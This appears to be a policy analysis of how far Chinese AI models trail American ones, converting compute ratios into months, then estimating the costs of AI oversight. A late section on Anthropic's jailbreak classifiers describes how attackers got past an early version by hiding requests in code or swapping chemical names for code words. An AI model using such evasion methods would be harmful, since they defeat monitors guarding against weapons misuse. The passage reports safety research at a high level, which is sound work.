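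Epoch's separate comparison of open-weight and closed models agrees with the longer series. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a gap slightly larger than the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. That implies a rate of about −0.14, although rounding either average by half a month could erase it.

The rate at which the gap narrows can also be calculated from how fast each side improves. It equals the Chinese speed divided by the American speed, minus one. Suppose Chinese models gain 8.4 points in six months. At 14 points a year, American models took 7.2 months to make the same gain, so the lag shrinks by 1.2 months in six, or 0.2 months per month. scaling01 fitted speeds of 16.2 points a year for Z.ai and 13.8 for Moonshot. Against a frontier moving at 14, Z.ai narrows the gap by 0.16 months per month and Moonshot doesn't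 narrow it. Against Anthropic's 18.1, both fall further behind, Z.ai by 0.10 months per month and Moonshot by 0.24 (own arithmetic).

### Tests on which China caught up faster

Other indexes show clear narrowing. The Artificial Analysis index averages about nine tests weighted towards professional work. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses it to find how many months earlier a closed model had reached the level of each record-setting open model. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. The gap therefore narrowed by an average of 0.36 months per month (own arithmetic), but V3 has the widest gap on the chart, so starting there makes the narrowing look fastest.

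scaling01's trend lines on the same index put China 2.9 months behind in July 2026 and overtaking the US in late 2027, a rate of about 0.18 (own arithmetic). The same blogger's trend lines on Epoch's index never cross. The difference probably lies in the tests, since scaling01 points out that the skills in the Artificial Analysis index are highly visible and easy for a developer to practise.

The gap narrowed most sharply on LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* describes a 5 October report in which Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, used LiveBench scores. The best Chinese model trailed the best US model by 15% early in 2026, about 9% in May and 3% in September, when DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. At the May-to-September pace, the gap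 would have closed in November.

Converting these percentages into months requires the strong assumption that the lag shrank in proportion to the percentage. If it did, and 15% in January corresponded to the seven months on Epoch's index, the September lag was 1.4 months and the lag narrowed by 0.7 months per month (own arithmetic). But Lea's last reading came right after a strong Chinese release. He cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

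There is also a practical argument, independent of any index, that the gap has narrowed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier but thought it was probably closer than R1 had been. If they are right, Epoch's low figure for January 2025 understates how far R1 trailed the frontier, and the true lag may have stayed flat or fallen slightly since then.

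### How much of the November gap came from new tests

In late November 2026 the trend seemed to reverse. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had scored 60 against 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The gap had grown from three points to 18 in about three months.

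Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times in 2026, which matters a lot for this comparison. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three tests with harder versions, dropped one and gave more weight to agent tasks. On 28 October it released version 5, its biggest overhaul since January. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 60% of the weight now rests on private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't train on.

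The series below draws on that article and Tom's Hardware for the autumn. The earlier scores come from *GLM-5 Scales Up* for February, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) for April, and the company's July update.

| Date in 2026 | Version of the tests | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 4 | GLM-5, 50 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | 3 |
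| 30 April | 4 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| July | 4.1 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| August | 4.1 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 60 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 3 |
| Before 28 October | 4.3 | best open model | leading model | 3 |
| 28 October | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
| Late November | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 |

According to IT之家, the change of tests alone widened the gap from three points to 12. The gap then grew by another six points, as Anthropic's new model raised the top score by seven and K3.1 Pro's score rose by one. The change of tests therefore accounts for about 60% of the apparent autumn widening (own arithmetic). GLM-5.3, which scored 60 in August, scores 32 on version 5.

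Tom's Hardware mentions the change of method but blames added tests such as Omniscience, which tracks how often a model makes things up. Omniscience was already in the index in August, according to Artificial Analysis' list. The shift to private questions is a better explanation, and it also fits the size of the gap on particular tests. On HLE-Diamond, a hard set of expert questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. However, K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work.

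Private tests are probably closer to the truth, and if so, China was already further behind in August than the old index suggested. LiveBench probably understated the gap too. V4.1 Flash came within 3% of the leader there in September, but it is 26 points below the leader on version 5. These results affect estimates of the lead at all of these dates. They aren't evidence that the lead grew in October, because the models themselves didn't change when the tests did.

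The six points added since then reflect one real event. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so two American companies had passed Opus 5.5 within weeks. American releases had a similar effect in September. K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by the middle of September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The gap was therefore near a peak in late November, whereas it was near a trough at the time of Lea's September reading.

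Artificial Analysis seems to recognize the problem with joining its scores into one series. Alongside version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index, which places models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale and borrows from Epoch's method.

### Epoch's six to seven months

Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch report as finding "a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch's own claim is narrower. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry scored models on a version of Epoch's index built for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed-weight frontier of six to seven months earlier.

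The comparison is with the closed frontier as a whole and covers only hacking skills. It is also not evidence that the gap widened in the autumn. The joint British and American tests in July implied that K3 had a cyber lag of at most about five months on the day it was released, and GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. Because the tests and models were different, a difference of one or two months is well within the error.

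### Why the gap narrowed

The most contested explanation is distillation, which gives a developer worked examples it would otherwise have to buy from experts or discover by experiment. In September, Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture.

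Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter post, argues that distillation isn't the main factor. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through more *post-training*, the later phases in which a developer refines a model by grading its work. This takes many practice tasks and the systems to run them, which a company can't copy from another model's answers. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a third as many as K3, and matched K3's score in August. The post also reports that American data companies sell Chinese developers many of the same practice tasks that American labs use.

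Reports from November weaken this argument somewhat. A person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model, and another source said they had slowed Moonshot too. The delays suggest that both companies had been using distillation. Both sources are anonymous, though, and *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Business Times article that carries the Reuters report, adds that Moonshot has turned to distilling from Google's and Meta's models.

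scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for the moment when Chinese progress became unnaturally fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. The blogger doesn't trust this as a measure of distillation, because a follower can see which directions worked and because the comparison picks out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

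Rented chips matter more for *pretraining*, the large first training run that builds a model's basic abilities. Export controls left Chinese companies free to use Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to Reuters' source. Lea puts more weight on skill, particularly Chinese researchers' ability to adapt their models to domestic hardware.

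Release schedules may also explain part of the narrowing. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and says this is probably the largest reason Chinese companies look so close. Longer testing by American companies would therefore narrow the gap between released models without narrowing the gap between the best models each side has built.

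### Why it may now widen

A US Commerce Department rule of 19 November 2026 requires data centres outside the US to get a licence before supplying Chinese companies with advanced computing power above a threshold equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), published on 3 December, adds that officials will decide case by case.

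The reported effects are delays to future models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has around three trillion parameters, in November, but Reuters' source now expects it in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. If it loses all its foreign computing power, it expects to take a year or more between releases, which would push Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027.

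American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic has improved its detection of it, and companies increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is also struggling with this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these defences mostly hurt interim releases, which depend on post-training, and that limits on rented computing power hurt flagship models. He expects the gap to widen in the near term.

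This is a sensible forecast, but the scores published so far don't confirm it. The rental rule came three weeks after Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and K3.1 Pro was already finished, so the rule can't explain the 18-point gap. Tom's Hardware's figure of "up to nine months" is also conditional. It combines Mozilla's September estimate that open models were three to six months behind with the assumption that the crackdown on distillation slows Chinese companies further.

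Chinese companies may also adapt. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building systems on Huawei's chips. He said 2027 would be the critical year for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

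### Narrowing rates to use

The rates from the different series fall on both sides of zero (own arithmetic, with the assumptions given above).

| Series | Period | Narrowing rate, months per month |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, R1 to K3 | January 2025 to July 2026 | −0.13 |
| Epoch AI, open against closed models | October 2025 to May 2026 | −0.14 |
| Epoch AI, K2.5 to K3 | January to July 2026 | +0.39 |
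| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | December 2024 to June 2026 | +0.36 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis trend | forecast from July 2026 | +0.18 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | January to September 2026 | about +0.7 |

Since early 2025, the evidence best fits a roughly constant lag with large jumps. Broad indexes that adjust for difficulty show little change or a slight widening. Indexes built on public, practical tasks show narrowing, though version 5 suggests that much of it would have disappeared with private questions. The jumps are too large to come from a steady rate of narrowing. K3 cut the lead on Epoch's scores overnight by as much as seven months of narrowing at yaroslavvb's rate would have.

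For a calculation about the coming year, it is therefore reasonable to assume no change in the gap as the central case. Zero lies between the rates from Epoch's long series and scaling01's forecast, and each rate differs from zero by no more than its own noise.

A high rate of 0.35 is defensible. It matches yaroslavvb's series and Epoch's for the first half of 2026, and at that rate the US would lose a little over four months of its lead in a year. LiveBench's 0.7 depends too heavily on one Chinese release to use. The high case would become more likely if licences for foreign data centres proved easy to get, or if the American training pauses of 2026 recurred.

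The **low rate is −0.25**, so the lead grows by three months a year. If Moonshot took twelve months over each step that used to take six, and the steps stayed the same size, its lag would grow by half a month every month. The low rate is half of that, to allow for developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have already begun moving to domestic chips. It is also close to the −0.24 that comes from comparing Moonshot's speed with Anthropic's. Until Epoch or CAISI has tested the models that Chinese companies train under the new rule, a government would be unwise to budget on the low rate.

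## Measuring the compute lead and converting it into months

Estimates of America's compute lead vary far more than estimates of its capability lead. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) gives the US about a fivefold lead in AI supercomputing capacity and is also the source of Scott Alexander's 31-fold projection. Both can be true because the first figure covers machines already running and the second covers a single year's new chips. Other estimates differ because China uses many chips it doesn't own, or because they compare companies instead of countries.

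Most researchers count compute in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The unit ignores memory and software, so it describes some chips badly. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100, although it is arguably better than an H100 at running models for customers, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

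### Chips that China owns, smuggles and rents

ChinaTalk estimated that China had bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents legally, made 904,000 itself and smuggled in 452,000. Chinese companies also had access to about 1.03 million in data centres abroad. The total is about 2.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. By this report's own arithmetic, which takes those five companies as the American total, the size of the American lead depends on which Chinese chips are counted.

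| Chinese compute counted | H100-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | 10 times |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 8 times |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 5 times |

Customs data give a result in the same range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, a ratio of about seven to one. This measure counts chips by location, so it misses Chinese companies' use of data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

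The fivefold figure is the most relevant to a race between models, and also the least certain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, which would put the lead between threefold and eightfold. ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the compute that China's models need for training and for serving users, and got nearly the same result. That is mildly reassuring, but ChinaTalk trusts the number only to within an order of magnitude.

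Smuggling is hard to count because only the shipments that are caught become public. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case involves $2.5 billion of servers that American prosecutors say Supermicro employees diverted. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected shipments, guessing that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light. It made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using Epoch's number in place of ChinaTalk's would lower the last row of the table from 5.0 to 4.7.

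Rented chips matter more, and they belong in the count for now because the evidence suggests that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs. Anthropic cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, and Moonshot also trains on rented compute. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can support such runs, because of the delays in long-distance connections. If the American licensing rule of November 2026 cut off access to rented chips completely, the eightfold figure would be better.

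The quality of Chinese chips pushes the ratio slightly the other way. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations, says DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, though its specifications imply 77%. Marking down all Chinese-made chips in the same proportion raises the American lead from 5.0 to 5.4 (own arithmetic). The discount is probably bigger for large training runs because, according to Epoch AI, the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

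### Where 10x, 31x and 11x come from

Scott Alexander's tenfold lead compares the total computing power on each side. He says in a footnote on Astral Codex Ten that his account of the race comes mostly from personal conversations. The figure is about right for the chips that China legally owns, but the lead is about half as large when measured against the chips that China can use.

The 31-fold figure is a projection the Institute for Progress made in October 2025. The institute counted chips in units of Nvidia's flagship B300, which is equivalent to about 3.8 H100s. It expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, with three quarters going to American customers, and Chinese companies to produce 167,000. Dividing the American customers' 5.17 million by 167,000 gives 31.

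The institute then assumed that China would smuggle 4% of American output, the same share as in 2024. That adds 276,000 to China's total and reduces the American lead to between 11.2 and 11.7 times, which Alexander rounds to ten. His "about twice" comes from scenarios in which China buys 45% of the chips Nvidia planned to make. The US would then add 2.4 times as much compute as China, or 1.7 times if each chip sold to China meant one fewer for everyone else. In the most extreme scenario, China adds slightly more than the US.

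These scenarios assumed sales of the B30A, a halved version of the B300. Trump decided not to allow B30A sales to China, but in December 2025 he allowed sales of the older H200. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies could not order the H200 until months later, and then only for specific institutions and uses.

By late 2026 there were better estimates of output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. With these figures and its other assumptions unchanged, the institute's calculation gives a lead of about 21 to 1 without smuggling and about 10 to 1 with it (own arithmetic, assuming that Nvidia makes 63% of American AI compute and that other Chinese companies make half as much as Huawei). The new estimates put Chinese output at about twice the institute's projection and American output about 40% above it. The lead with smuggling, which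 is the more realistic estimate, barely changed.

Anthropic says Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match McGuire's aggressive scenario, which doubles the highest public estimates of Huawei's output. In McGuire's median scenario, the share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is just under 4%, so Huawei has done about as well as in the aggressive scenario. But a 25-to-1 gap between the companies doesn't mean a 25-to-1 gap between the countries, because China also buys, smuggles and rents American chips.

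Anthropic's elevenfold figure for tighter controls is based on a study that Anthropic doesn't name in the text. The figure is very close to the Institute for Progress' estimate for a ban on chip exports. If that estimate is the source, the figure describes compute added in one year and assumes that smuggling continues.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and that Huawei made 800,000, a ratio of less than six. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, therefore overstated the gap in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, by saying that American companies likely produce more AI chips than Chinese companies "by two orders of magnitude". The gap approaches a hundredfold only in computing power, and only on the lowest estimates of Huawei's output.

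### How additions change the total

New chips soon make up most of a country's AI compute. Frontier developers have kept using each generation of chips for about four years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old by December. The ratio between two countries' installed compute therefore moves quickly towards the ratio between their recent additions.

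Adding the 2026 figures to the end-of-2025 stock gives an American lead of about nine at the end of 2026, excluding rented chips. If Chinese companies' rentals tripled like everything else, the lead would be between five and six (own arithmetic, same assumptions as above). The lead is fairly stable at five to nine, and most of the uncertainty is about rentals.

Huawei is unlikely to change this soon. It lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and Epoch AI expects its output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. American policy on sales, smuggling and rentals will probably affect China's total more than Huawei does.

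### What one developer can put into one model

No single company can use all of a country's compute. The chips that trained the best American models belong mostly to cloud companies, which also rent them to thousands of other customers and use them for their own products. By Epoch AI's estimate, Elon Musk's xAI had about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China's total was about four times xAI's (own arithmetic). If Beijing could pool all its companies' chips, it would have more compute than xAI and possibly more than any other American developer, but Chinese companies also compete with one another.

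The size of the biggest data centre also matters for a single large training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 by early 2028. The comparison with Colossus 2 is unusually harsh on China because its leading developers train on Nvidia chips elsewhere, including abroad.

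### Converting the ratio into months

A compute lead can be converted into time by finding when the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute and its compute grows g-fold each year. Then t years ago it had its present compute divided by g^t. Setting g^t equal to R and solving for t gives

t = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold lead is worth exactly one year. A 25-fold lead is worth two years, so the months grow much more slowly than the ratio. The follower's own growth rate doesn't appear, because the formula looks back at the leader's past.

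Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, Horinger's fourteenfold gap corresponds to about 27 months (own arithmetic). The largest data centre in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly Horinger's size in November 2026, 27 months later.

The growth rate for converting a lead in models into months should be that of the compute used to develop them. McGuire estimates that compute for frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grows about fourfold a year. Assuming fivefold growth is therefore slightly fast and makes the lead look a little shorter. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, fivefold growth in compute becomes 15-fold growth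 in effective compute (own arithmetic throughout).

| American compute lead | Months if g = 5 | Months if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 | 3 |
| 5 times | 12 | 7 |
| 10 times | 17 | 10 |
| 31 times | 26 | 15 |

Which column applies depends on whether Chinese companies have the latest American algorithms. An American company that had a fifth of its present compute a year ago was also using the algorithms of that time. If a Chinese company has a fifth of the American company's compute today and is limited to year-old algorithms, it is a full year behind, as in the column for g = 5. If it already knows the latest algorithms, it gets more out of its chips than the American company did a year ago, and the lag is only seven months.

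Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute lead is worth one to two years, which fits the slower rate. But he also argues that most advances made in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. If he is right, the faster rate applies, and a tenfold lead is worth about ten months.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that more compute produces better algorithms as well as bigger models, because it allows more experiments. It thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its controls. That would take a compute ratio of 5 to 25 if Chinese companies learned nothing from American algorithms, and 15 to 225 if they learned everything at once (own arithmetic). An elevenfold compute lead would therefore secure 12 months only if the US kept many of its ideas to itself.

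Using a growth rate from a different series can change the answer more than any of this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a tenfold lead would equal 30 months (own arithmetic). But much of that compute never goes into developing models, so that growth rate is a poor guide to how quickly the frontier moves.

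### Why the measured lead is shorter

At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold compute lead would put Chinese models 17 months behind. The measured lead is about six months, with a range of four to eight. A six-month lead corresponds to a compute ratio of 2.2 at fivefold annual growth, or 3.9 at 15-fold (own arithmetic).

Much of the mismatch comes from the inputs. Counting the chips that China smuggles and rents cuts the ratio from ten to five, and the prediction from 17 months to 12. Assuming that ideas spread instantly cuts the prediction further, to seven months. Because China's total is uncertain, the prediction at 15-fold growth ranges from five to nine months, which overlaps with the measured range. This is weak confirmation, because the assumption that ideas spread instantly is the one that brings the prediction closest to the measurements.

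Several other effects probably shorten the lead further:

- **Distillation** lets Chinese models improve by more than their developers' own chips would allow.
- **American compute is divided among rivals.** Companies repeat each other's experiments, and no single one can use the national total. This shortens the national lead only if American compute is more divided than China's. If five companies on each side shared the chips equally, every American company would still have five times as many as its Chinese counterpart.
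- **American companies have more customers to serve.** China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. If American developers spent half their chips on customers and Chinese ones spent a fifth, a fivefold lead in total compute would be a threefold lead in compute for development. That is worth five months at 15-fold growth instead of seven (own arithmetic; the two shares are invented for illustration).
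- **Extra compute has diminishing returns.** A company with ten times as many chips can't find good ideas ten times faster, because many experiments overlap or must wait for the results of others.

The evidence on how much compute goes to serving customers is mixed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research and a minority for training and running its public models. Its sales have grown a lot since then, so that split may have changed. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the top developers.

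Diminishing returns to compute don't always shorten a lead measured in time. If compute were the only source of progress, the follower would still reach each level when its compute matched what the leader had used, however little each extra chip added. The lead shrinks when progress also comes from something both sides share, such as published algorithms. Suppose the effect of compute rises as its square root, so that ten times the compute has only about three times the effect, while shared algorithms improve threefold a year. A fivefold compute lead is then worth about five months, again down from seven (own arithmetic).

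Each of these effects could account for a month or two, so the six-month figure can't show which matters most. That limits what the formula can predict. For example, nobody knows how much of the compute lead would turn into a longer capability lead if the US stopped distillation completely.

### Spending chips or spending months

American companies are ahead in capability partly because they have more chips, so a government that added a 17-month compute lead to a six-month capability lead would count much of the same advantage twice. It can't use the 11-month difference between the two leads as extra time either, because most of that difference has already gone to Chinese companies through rented chips and shared ideas, or comes from counting chips that nobody uses to develop models.

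A delay uses up the capability lead. If American companies had to wait three months before training their next models, having nine times as many chips as China wouldn't give them the three months back, although it might help them recover some ground afterwards. Any oversight that mainly takes time should therefore be counted against the six-month capability lead, or against four months to be safe.

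Oversight that mainly takes chips, such as running a second model to check the first one's work, can draw on the compute lead. It delays development only to the extent that it takes chips away from it. By the formula, a developer that permanently gave up a tenth of its compute would lose less than a month at either growth rate (own arithmetic). The formula is more reliable for small changes like this than for the whole lead, because distillation and the division of chips among companies stay roughly the same before and after. Chips could also come from the large share of American compute that doesn't develop frontier models, which Epoch AI notes includes uses such as the AI features in Google's search engine. Companies would then lose sales or have slower products instead of losing months.

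Export policy can also widen or narrow the compute lead. If the November rule ended all Chinese rentals abroad, the lead would rise from five times to eight, adding two to three months. McGuire considers Nvidia exporting three million H200s to China in a year. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips would more than double China's compute and halve the American lead to about 2.4 times, shortening it by three to five months (own arithmetic on the stock at the end of 2025, ignoring any chips that American customers would lose).

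## Pricing the oversight

An estimate of what oversight requires has to count chips and delay separately, because chips use up a lead in compute and delay uses up a lead in time. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who grade its answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. The performance tax is the ability the model loses by being aligned.

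Dividing the development tax further into chips and people is useful because a country can have spare chips but too few people who can judge a difficult proof. The four costs are then extra compute, expert labour, delay and lost capability.

### Trading one cost for another

Leike measures an aligned model's lost capability by the extra compute needed to make up for it. Suppose the model does worse than its unaligned version, but catches up if it attempts every task twice and keeps the better answer. Running it then takes twice as much compute, which is a performance tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30% by our arithmetic. Leike says 40%, but those tasks would have needed one attempt anyway, so only three of the four are extra.

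Leike's experience at OpenAI gives rough estimates of alignment's development cost and delay. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions, cost perhaps 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Leike thinks most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the percentage should fall as training runs grow. OpenAI needed about nine months to get from the pretrained GPT-3 to an aligned model, but by the time Leike wrote, it could do this in three by reusing its code and data.

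Leike doubts these savings will carry over to more capable models, which will need AI-assisted evaluation. Developers were still building the tools for this when he wrote, so the first use of such methods may cause a delay closer to nine months than three.

The performance tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which is about 135 times bigger (own arithmetic). But the result reflects which answers people liked, so it is a poor guide to work that they can't check.

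The highest bearable tax depends on who pays it. A company selling access to its model might find even 10% prohibitive, because its customers can switch easily. Leike thinks AI systems doing alignment research could bear a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original cost. If the research for a new model would be 1% of the model's development cost without the tax, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. A government could therefore sensibly fund oversight research that uses methods no company would choose for a product.

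### Watching a model while it works

The best measurements come from a safeguard that Anthropic built for its Claude models. Users sometimes try to *jailbreak* a model by phrasing a request so that it answers something it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous field, such as making chemical weapons. To block jailbreaks, Anthropic writes a list of what Claude may and may not help with, generates example conversations from the list, and uses them to train smaller models called Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers monitor each conversation and stop the answer if it turns harmful.

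Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the extra compute of the first usable version as moderate, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at 23.7%. That version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and Claude refused 0.38% more harmless requests.

The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a file of computer code, or by having Claude replace the names of chemicals with code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. The single classifier caught more attacks but cost 50% more.

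They then reduced the compute this took in two steps. First, they put a smaller model, which used about a third as much compute, in front of the main classifier. The small model read every conversation and passed on about 10% of them. They then replaced the small model with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no extra compute and passed on about 5.5% of conversations.

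The saving follows from a short formula. If the first stage costs s, passes on a share f of the conversations, and the second stage costs c, the total is

cost = s + f × c

Putting the small model in front takes 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. Putting the probe in front takes 0.055, about one-eighth as much (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues also measured a roughly eightfold saving.

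The table lists the four systems in the comparison. The middle column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that the first system had the same 23.7% overhead as the published system.

| System | Compute, first system = 100 | Share of the model's running cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 18.7 |
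| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 36% | 8.9 |
| Small model first, then main classifier | 27.8 | 6.6% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, then main classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 5.1 |

There is good evidence that the cost has fallen. Cunningham and colleagues ran the last system on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would probably be higher for a model cheaper to run.

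The evidence that the last system is also the hardest to break is more limited, because attackers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate they would have found three or four (own arithmetic), so luck could explain much of the difference. All the researchers work at Anthropic, which sells the models that the classifiers protect.

Developers can evidently cut a safeguard's compute overhead a great deal in about a year once they know what to look for. But Anthropic tuned these classifiers to recognise a short list of weapons topics, while scalable oversight has to catch errors that nobody has listed in advance. A first stage that uses little compute passes on only the conversations that look suspicious, so it would miss a subtly wrong proof. The 1% is therefore a floor for the overhead of oversight, and the early 23.7% is a better guide to what a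 new method will need at first.

### What safety training does to reasoning

Safety training, unlike an external classifier, changes the model itself and can damage its abilities. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *Safety Tax*. They took reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters, whose training in reasoning had made them more willing to answer harmful questions, and trained each one further on 1,000 examples of refusing such questions. One set of examples had a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. The other, from a collection called SafeChain, had long passages of reasoning.

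For each model, the table gives the score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, followed by the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

| Model | Before safety training | After short refusals | After reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4% | 35.4 / 0.8% | 51.5 / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 / 50.7% | 40.4 / 6.3% | 54.5 / 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 / 29.5% | 34.9 / 1.2% | 41.4 / 30.5% |

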